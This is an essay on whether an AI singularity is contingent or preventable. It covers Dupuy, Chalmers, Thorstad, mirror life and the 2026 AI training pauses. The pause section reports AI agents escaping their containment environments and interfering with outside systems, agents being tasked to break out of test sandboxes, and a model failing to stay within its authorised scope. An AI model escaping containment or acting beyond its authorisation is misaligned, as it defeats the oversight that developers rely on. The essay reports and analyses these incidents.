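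Dupuy's other evidence also concerns belief. He says governments used to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he cites an English researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. But people can fail to believe in a danger that is possible. Dupuy seems to accept this when he writes about ecosystems. He says that they collapse or turn into something else beyond certain critical thresholds, and that the warning comes only when it is too late, so people nearing these thresholds must on no account cross them. This is a version of the hindsight reading, because the thresholds exist before anyone reaches them.

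In Dupuy's paradox of prevention, people have to believe that a catastrophe is possible in order to prevent it. If they succeed, it does not happen, so it still seems impossible and their efforts look wasted.

### Branching time and projected time

Dupuy contrasts two pictures of time. In the ordinary picture, which he calls "occurring time", the future branches like a decision tree. History follows one branch, and the others remain things that could have happened. A warning describes the branch people would have taken if they had not acted. Dupuy writes of an averted disaster that "it will forever remain true that it could have taken place", so the warning was not mistaken.

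Dupuy objects to this picture on practical grounds. According to Guggenberger's summary in *Enlightened Doomsaying* (2017), he argues that people who see the future as a realm of many possibilities will never settle on a serious common strategy. Dupuy therefore proposes "projected time", a loop in which people's expectations of the future shape what they do, and what they do produces the future. A forecast is sound if it leads to the future it described. In projected time, the future is fixed, and anything that is not part of the present or the future is impossible.

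Dupuy's model is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners consulted widely to produce an image of the future that people would want and find credible enough to act on. If the plan forecasts more cars and more steel, carmakers build factories because they expect enough steel, steelmakers build furnaces because they expect demand from carmakers, and the forecast comes true.

The same method fails for disasters, because a forecast that frightens people into preventing a disaster turns out to be false. Dupuy compares this to a judge who kills people destined to commit crimes, so the crimes never happen. He admits that projected time makes the problem worse, because prevention requires a possible event that does not happen, and projected time has no such events.

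Dupuy's solution, "enlightened doomsaying", is to coordinate around an image of the future repulsive and credible enough that people will act to block it, "barring an accident". The disaster stays in the future as an accident with a small probability, $\varepsilon$, which makes the threat real, and the threat works with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were exactly zero, the disaster would not be in the future at all, and the threat would stop working.

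A simple model shows why zero is special. Suppose that experts announce a probability $p$ of disaster, and that people's reaction makes the true probability $f(p)$. The experts are right if

$$f(p) = p$$

If experts announce zero risk, nobody takes precautions and the disaster is certain, so its actual probability is $f(0) = 1$. If they announce any risk above zero, people prevent the disaster, so $f(p) = 0$. No announcement can then be correct. But if even the best precautions leave a 1% chance of an accident, $f(p) = 0.01$ whenever $p$ is above zero, and experts who announce 1% are right.

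Dupuy would not accept this version, because it treats the accident as one of two branches. He says the accident is inscribed in a future that is itself partly indeterminate, and compares this to a superposition of two states in quantum mechanics. But the model jumps at zero in the same way without a fixed future, so the jump is not evidence for projected time. The jump also depends on people overreacting to the smallest warning. If they took precautions in proportion to the announced risk, so that $f(p) = 1 - p$, a forecast of 50% would be correct without any accident.

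In Dupuy's defence, he has said elsewhere that a metaphysics of time has to be consistent and useful but doesn't have to be true. That makes projected time harder to refute, but it also means projected time doesn't support the creation reading. If people adopt a picture of time because it moves them to act, they have no reason to conclude from it that averted disasters were impossible.

Its usefulness is doubtful too. Someone who thinks the disaster is fixed may see no point in doing anything about it. Guggenberger says that people looking back after the catastrophe will ask what they could have done to prevent it. This is a good question to ask in advance, but it makes sense only if they could have acted differently, which is impossible in projected time.

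### Aristotle's sea battle

The dispute about whether the future is already settled is much older. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle imagines one person saying that there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another denying it. It seems one of them must already be right. But if it is already true that there will be a battle, it is hard to see how the admirals could avoid it, and if it is already false, how they could bring one about. Everything would then happen by necessity, and deliberating would be pointless.

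Aristotle thought this absurd. On the traditional reading, which scholars dispute, he concluded that a battle must either happen or not, but that neither prediction is true yet. Philosophers call such undecided matters future contingents.

Another common response accepts that one of the predictions is true today but denies that this makes the battle unavoidable. A true prediction of a battle entails that the battle will happen, but that does not make the battle itself necessary, just as "inevitable barring defeaters" does not mean inevitable. The prediction is true because the admirals will fight, and it would be false if they were going to make peace. Dupuy likewise calls it a fallacy to infer from free will that the future is unreal.

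On both responses, the sea battle is possible today and may not happen, so neither supports the creation reading. Schulthess notes that Bergson did not share Aristotle's worry that true predictions would make the future necessary, because he thought there are no predictions of radically new things that could be true. Sea battles are a familiar kind of event, so this reasoning does not cover them.

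Projected time is closer to the doctrine of Diodorus Cronus, who was active shortly after Aristotle and counted as possible only what is or will be true. Most philosophers since have found this too strict, because a glass that never breaks could still have broken.

### What an averted crossing was

Suppose a dam that can hold 40 million cubic metres of water contains 38 million, and forecasters expect a storm to add 5 million. The engineers release 6 million before the storm arrives. The storm then adds 5 million, the reservoir peaks at 37 million, and the dam does not overflow. Farmers whose fields were soaked by the release ask why it was necessary.

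The engineers can answer them. Thirty-eight million and five million make forty-three million, which is three million more than the dam can hold. Each figure measures something real, and together they are good evidence about a flood that never happened. On the ordinary view, the engineers averted a flood that could have taken place. Philosophers often explain this by considering situations in which the engineers kept the gates shut, but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. In those situations, the same storm falls on the same reservoir, and the water goes over the dam.

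Bergson could accept most of this. He might deny that a particular flood, down to the houses it would ruin, already existed as a possibility, but he could still say that nothing prevented a flood until the engineers opened the gates.

In projected time, a flood was impossible because none occurred, so the engineers averted nothing by releasing the water. The same would be true if they had released that water in a dry month, with the reservoir half empty. Projected time therefore doesn't distinguish a necessary precaution from a pointless one, and engineers need that distinction when they are deciding whether to open the gates.

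The rule also leaves no room for contingency. If a crossing never happens, it was impossible. If it does happen, its failure to happen is not part of the present or the future, so not crossing was impossible and the crossing was necessary. Dupuy accepts this consequence and calls what actually happens "itself a necessity". Anyone who interprets "exists only when crossed" his way must therefore give up the claim that a singularity is contingent.

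Bergson wanted an open future and would have refused to go that far. He could call a crossing contingent if nothing rules it out or guarantees it. But then "possible" means only "not impossible", and in that sense a threshold can exist before anyone crosses it, though the details of what follows would not yet exist.

The same reasoning applies to a singularity that people prevent. Suppose that governments halted AI research shortly before machines could do all of it, when the best estimate of the feedback parameter $r$ was 1.2 and the margin of error reached down to 0.9. If $r$ was 1.2 and there was enough computing power and data, the halt averted an intelligence explosion. If $r$ was 0.9, it averted some further progress that would have slowed down anyway. One of these would be true even if no one could find out which. But the halt would also have ended the research that might have narrowed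 the estimate, so its defenders would have less evidence to offer their critics than the engineers had for the farmers.

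## Chalmers's argument that a singularity follows unless something prevents it

A ban on AI research averts an intelligence explosion only if one would have happened without the ban. Chalmers's 2010 argument that one would happen is the most careful. He set it out in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

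Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is roughly this:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
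4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour, which is all he requires of AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that intelligent beings would still find that it had evolved on theirs. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

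The second premise depends on whether people can improve the method that produces AI. Chalmers observes that some methods don't allow this, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies, and a more exact simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent than the brain. But programmers can improve almost any program, and he expects the same of machine learning.

The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. If every machine can design a successor that is better by at least some fixed amount, and does so, then the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence.

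In each step, the word "will" comes from a definition. Chalmers assumes that anyone who can do something, wants to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. The substantive claims are all about what people and machines can do.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. But returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%.

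| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as people, which Chalmers suggests as a possible standard for superintelligence. If the percentage gain halves with each generation, no machine reaches 122 on a scale where human intelligence is 100. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also describes this kind of limit.

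Intelligence can eventually pass any level even if the gains keep shrinking. This happens, for example, if each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). But a hundredfold increase would then take about $6 \times 10^{19}$ generations, or some two trillion years at one generation per second. A singularity therefore requires gains that continue without shrinking too quickly.

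The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because ever smaller steps can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined every step as being at least a certain size. This makes the argument valid, but McDermott can then ask why a step of that size should always be available.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. A 10% gain in ability might therefore lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. In his reply to the 26 commentaries on his paper, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it.

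He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers thinks the limits of the human brain would probably make the gains shrink, and that machine design may be different. I think the parody is useful because it has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make Good's conclusion plausible.

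The table also leaves out time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". At one generation a year, 49 generations take about half a century, and at one a month they take about four years. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no finite-time singularity, because each generation adds only a finite amount and infinitely many generations would take for ever. Chalmers's conclusion requires reasonably quick generations, though not infinitely many of them. He expects generations to be quick because AI+ would probably run on hardware much faster than a brain.

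Ord also describes a kind of growth that falls between an exponential and a finite-time singularity. Suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

where $A$ is the capability of AI. Starting from about 2.7, $A$ reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two, and 500 million after three, but it is finite on every date. Economists' models of AI research usually make growth depend on a power of $A$, which rules this case out. An intelligence explosion could therefore keep speeding up without heading for an infinity.

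### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle to a singularity. Structural obstacles are facts about intelligence that prevent it from amplifying itself. For example, human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. Correlation obstacles would let one ability explode without the others. Machines might become ever better at programming, for instance, but no better at science. Manifestation obstacles stop people or machines from using an ability they have.

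Only manifestation obstacles are defeaters. Some are situational, such as a world war, a nanotechnology accident, or a shortage of energy or money. The rest are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor, because people designed it to decline or because it concluded that a successor would be against its interests.

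Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he considers it far from obvious that there will be any. He doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first.

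Somebody might also build a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors. Chalmers accepts that a singularity might be inevitable if this were the first AI+, but if others already existed, they might be able to control it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building such a controller, an "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone else from creating AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, a more capable ordinary machine would probably exist.

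### Whether the qualification empties the argument

Chalmers's claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it could be false, because he does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater. Suppose that there is no war and no ban, that everyone wants superintelligence, and that the machines still stall at 121, as in the right-hand column of the table. There would be no defeater and no AI++, so his conclusion would be false. If anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, nobody could refute the claim.

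Some obstacles are hard to classify under this definition. Suppose the machines stall because the next one would need more electricity than the world can produce. Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, so his conclusion survives. A critic could say that machines without enough electricity were never able to build the next one, which would make the obstacle structural. Chalmers admits that the distinction is unclear but thinks it hardly matters for his purposes. It matters more to anyone testing his claim, because a defender could blame every plateau on a shortage of something. Limited computing power for experiments, which may be the main obstacle to runaway progress in AI software, could be classified either way.

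Even with a clear definition, the argument can't make a singularity more likely than the absence of defeaters. Someone who is 80% confident in the premises and independently gives a 50% chance of there being no defeaters can get a probability of only 40% from the argument. Chalmers sets deadlines of centuries, which makes his premises easier to believe but also gives defeaters more time. If there were a 1% chance each year of something ending AI research for good, research would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 13% chance of lasting two.

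Many defeaters would be temporary, however. A war that set research back fifty years would delay AI++ without preventing it, and might not even push it past Chalmers's deadline. A ban has to last, because people need to build a self-improving machine only once.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the third premise. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history.

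That takes very fast growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years. Most defenders of the hypothesis have faster growth in mind. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

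Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks such growth is so unusual that its defenders need strong reasons to expect it, beyond showing that it is physically possible.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Machines might be better than people at keeping track of what is already known, but he argues that they too would have only the harder ideas left to find.

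He also expects bottlenecks, since an algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and one slow process among these could hold up the whole loop. Physical limits are a related worry, because the best transistors are only about ten atoms across and shrinking them further gets harder and more expensive.

The last reason is that performance can improve much more slowly than computing power grows. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

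This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. But this point helps him only if he can say which measure matters and show that design ability keeps pace with it.

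Chalmers can avoid measuring intelligence. He needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Ord points out that economists' models measure software efficiency instead, so they describe an explosion in efficiency or in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

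### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad mainly objects that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person covers a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will hold up through many generations of self-improvement. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and Turing's computer couldn't design anything. I think these objections succeed, leaving the proportionality thesis possible but almost unsupported by the example.

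Bostrom offers more detail. He writes the growth of intelligence, $I$, as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $O$ is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into design, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that machines do the designing, so that $O$ is proportional to $I$. If $R$ is constant, growth is exponential. If $R$ falls in proportion to $1/I$, growth is proportional to $I^2$, which gives the same hyperbola as von Foerster's population equation.

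Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because of plausible improvements such as faster hardware, more training data, and adjustments to the first simulated brain. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think they would help for long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that machines might begin to improve quickly once their general reasoning passed a certain level. Thorstad replies that these suggestions mostly restate the hypothesis.

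Bostrom's historical argument starts from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling as $1/I$. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, because keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much semiconductor research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that an increase in transistors is not the same as an increase in intelligence.

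Ideas can become much harder to find without ruling out an explosion, so the objection about effort is weaker than it may seem. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while effort doubled just over four times. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which would put the feedback parameter $r$ at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Recalcitrance would have fallen slightly more slowly than $1/I$, and Bostrom's equation would still have a finite-time singularity.

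Thorstad's case against Bostrom rests mostly on his other objection, that transistors are not intelligence. This objection is a good one because a chip with twice as many transistors does not design chips twice as well, and chip research also needs factories.

### Replies since 2024

The most direct reply is *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft that the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought posted in 2025. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also support the stronger growth assumptions with evidence and a mathematical model. A reader found two errors in the draft's figures for the feedback parameter, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson acknowledged them.

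The same reader questioned their assumption that doubling computing power doubles research labour. He argued that, in OpenAI's own results, accuracy improves only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. The reply was that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different tasks in parallel, so the accuracy of one answer is the wrong comparison. If a laboratory could copy its best engineer, Ava, each copy would be as good as she is, whereas hiring more people means accepting weaker candidates. The reader thought a few Avas would be useful but that a company full of them would be a "groupthink factory", with the same blind spots everywhere. Both could be right, since a few dozen copies might add labour in proportion to their number even if a million would not.

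The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It defends the more modest claim that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' capabilities by enough to matter for safety. This claim is more credible, but it doesn't describe a threshold. Capabilities can change quickly by a factor of two or a thousand, and nothing marks the point at which the change becomes a singularity.

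Thorstad cites the population forecast for 2026 as a warning against projecting rapid growth. In his reply, Ord agrees that something will almost certainly stop growth before it becomes infinite. But he argues that a hyperbola could still describe AI well for a limited time, which would be long enough to transform the world if the limit were many orders of magnitude above today's level. Thorstad could accept this and still ask for evidence that the limit is that high.

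*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed but finds some support for the idea that returns to software research could be high enough for hyperbolic growth. It cites a review of twelve arguments for and against explosive economic growth from AI, which gave even odds of such growth by the end of this century. These are judgements, and explosive growth in this sense, a tenfold acceleration of the economy, is much less than the hypothesis Thorstad criticises requires. But they are hard to reconcile with his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His wording has also softened. In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis, while the published version calls them "undersupported" and recommends "low credence".

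Recent progress affects some of Thorstad's reasons more than others. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so the feedback loop is no longer hypothetical, and the claim that it might accelerate is less extraordinary than it was in 2022. But the best estimates still put the feedback below the threshold, and no one has observed it over many generations. Software has kept improving quickly, but research effort has grown about as fast, which is what he would expect if ideas were becoming harder to find. Experiments, chips and electricity also remain bottlenecks.

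### Two ways for a singularity not to happen

Suppose no singularity has happened by 2300. Returns to intelligence might have diminished too quickly for any laboratory to set off an intelligence explosion. Or it might have been possible to meet the threshold condition, but nobody did because of a war, a treaty or a lack of interest. The singularity was historically contingent only if somebody could have met the condition.

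Chalmers's structural obstacles are reasons to think a singularity impossible, while his defeaters are reasons to think it contingent. Most of Thorstad's reasons, if they are right, point towards impossibility, although he says they do not show a singularity to be physically impossible. Bottlenecks could support either view, because a mathematical limit on how fast an algorithm can run would hold whatever people did, but a shortage of power stations depends on whether people build them.

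Failed attempts to produce a singularity would not easily show that one is impossible. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold, through enough generations, for just one kind of machine that people are able to build. If today's methods reached a plateau, that would be evidence about those methods. Researchers might also spend a century on a method with diminishing returns and overlook another that would have worked. The absence of a singularity would then still be an accident of history, even without a ban or a disaster.

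The difference matters even when forecasts agree. Suppose two people each give a singularity a 20% chance. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it is impossible, but is certain that people will cause it if they can. The other is sure it is possible but thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will prevent it. If governments then announced that they would stop trying to prevent it, the first person's forecast would stay at 20% and the second's would rise to nearly 100%.

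## Technologies held back: mirror life and the AI pauses of 2026

Chalmers doubted that active prevention could hold off a singularity forever. People have sometimes declined to build technologies that seemed within reach, and these cases offer some evidence on whether he was right. If such restraint always failed eventually, any possible singularity would be nearly inevitable, and only its timing would be uncertain.

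### The case that reachable technologies always arrive

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argued in a 2001 essay of that name that each stage of technical progress supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. His best evidence is the price of computing, which fell along a fairly smooth curve through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, with hardly any effect from wars or the Great Depression.

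The smoothness of the curve suggests that no single firm or country mattered much while nearly everyone wanted cheaper computers. It can't show what would have happened if governments had tried to stop the trend, because none did. Cheaper computing may also not be enough for a singularity. In an extract from his book *2062*, published on Scroll.in, the AI researcher Toby Walsh distinguishes being good at a task from being good at learning. His example is Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people can but did not become a faster learner as a result. The distinction still holds, but the example is dated because AI systems now help to improve learning algorithms.

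Bostrom made a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposed that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

Bostrom's condition concerns development in general, so a world that banned AI research but continued work on medicine, energy and chip design would still meet it. On his conjecture, someone would eventually build the banned machines anyway. A lasting ban, which Chalmers would call a defeater, would therefore be a counterexample to the conjecture. Bostrom acknowledged that it could fail in this way, if research continued but people never developed some technology that they could have developed. But the conjecture has no deadline, so no period of restraint, however long, could refute it.

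Simultaneous discoveries seem to support the conjecture. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). In 1961, Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. He thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person were about to be made by someone else.

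These lists are good evidence that technology rarely depends on one person. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. But both men wanted it and had learned the same chemistry, so the case doesn't show what happens when everyone capable of a discovery decides against it. The lists also include only discoveries that somebody made.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples. The share of apples that exactly $k$ people reach for is about

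$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

This gives 184 apples with two people reaching for them, 61 with three and 15 with four, close to Merton's figures, though he found more cases with five or more discoverers than chance predicts. It also gives 368 apples that nobody touches. If discovery works like this, people miss more than a third of what they could find in any one period, but a later generation may still find it. Price's model therefore counts against the idea that every technology arrives as soon as it is possible, but not against Bostrom's conjecture.

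### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life, which nobody has built, would be an organism made entirely of such molecules, most plausibly a bacterium at first.

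In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against trying to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. All of them might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. It would be able to use fewer nutrients, but a sufficiently robust one might still spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence.

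The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and the genome pioneer Craig Venter. Some of them had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on a mirror cell until she changed course in 2023, according to Common Dreams. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several others had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal until they concluded from their own analysis that it was dangerous. No law required them to stop, which counts against the view that the people closest to a discovery will always race to make it.

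The news site KZ24 (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could spread past natural biological barriers, and that specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the risk. It adds that British government advisers were less sure how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, because a structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. The Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026) says scientists know of no group actively trying to build a mirror organism, but Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* says some laboratories have stated a viable mirror cell as a goal.

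It is also unclear where researchers should stop. Most of them want to keep making mirror molecules for medicine. A mirror ribosome, the mirror image of the machinery that builds proteins, could make these molecules in quantity, but RBC-Ukraine (2026) calls developing one a direct step towards a mirror organism. If researchers build the parts and only hold off on assembling them, anyone who later ignores the ban will have less to do.

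*Mirror Life* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, sets the goal that nobody who can build a mirror organism, now or later, decides to do so. RAND thinks a weaker goal would not be enough, because there may be few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Building a mirror organism is a contingent threshold in the relevant sense, since people have described the danger in advance and are trying to make sure that nobody ever meets the condition for it.

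So far, though, nobody can build a mirror organism. Two of the authors estimated in Think Global Health that the necessary technology is 10 to 30 years away. Holding back also gives up little, because mirror molecules offer most of the expected benefits without a mirror organism. The case shows that scientists can give up an ambition before they are able to achieve it. It won't test Bostrom's conjecture until some laboratory can build a mirror bacterium but doesn't want to.

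### Human cloning and gene editing

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of technologies that people resisted despite having reasons to pursue them. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, its co-founder Katja Grace listed many candidates, including nuclear power and geoengineering. Human cloning and human genetic modification, which she mentions together, have turned out differently from each other.

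There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person, although scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Many countries ban human cloning, and there has been no rush to try it in those that don't. This looks like widespread restraint that has lasted nearly thirty years, but it is hard to know how much cloning would have happened without the bans, because few people want a clone and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth.

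Nearly everyone accepted the norm against editing human embryos for pregnancy, but one person was enough to break it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered. Most of his colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

The norm recovered because two edited children did not lead to a rush of others. Restraint that survives an occasional breach may be enough for gene editing, but it would not be enough for a mirror bacterium, which would multiply by itself, or an intelligence explosion, in which each machine would build the next.

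### What the AI companies stopped in 2026

The AI pauses of 2026 are better evidence in one respect, because companies stopped work they already knew how to do. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and interfered with outside systems.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | It resumed, and the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
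| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | It resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | It had released Astra 6.2 by late November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November | It planned to begin in January at the earliest |

OpenAI's summer pause was partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored limited access fairly quickly. It said its new security standards had caused great cost and delay.

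The September pause went further but was shorter, lasting 11 days according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training.

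Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was the only item in the table that looked like a refusal, but OpenAI continued the series. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, his Thanksgiving newsletter, that the company had since released Astra 6.2.

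On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

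Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The article accepts that some delay was real, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

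Every company that paused training meant to resume once it had better safeguards. The pauses show that companies can choose to delay their progress, even when this puts them at some disadvantage. No company tried to give up a capability permanently, so the pauses are not evidence that one would.

### Slowing down without stopping

Before the autumn, a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had asked the field to prepare for a possible slowdown. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people went on to debate when slowing down would be wise.

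Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies seek agreement with authoritarian states. He hoped that pacing, which he said did not mean halting, would gain perhaps "an extra year or two" for safety research.

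His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He also thinks people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The essay also introduces a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News' Chinese edition says he compares the waiting period to the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

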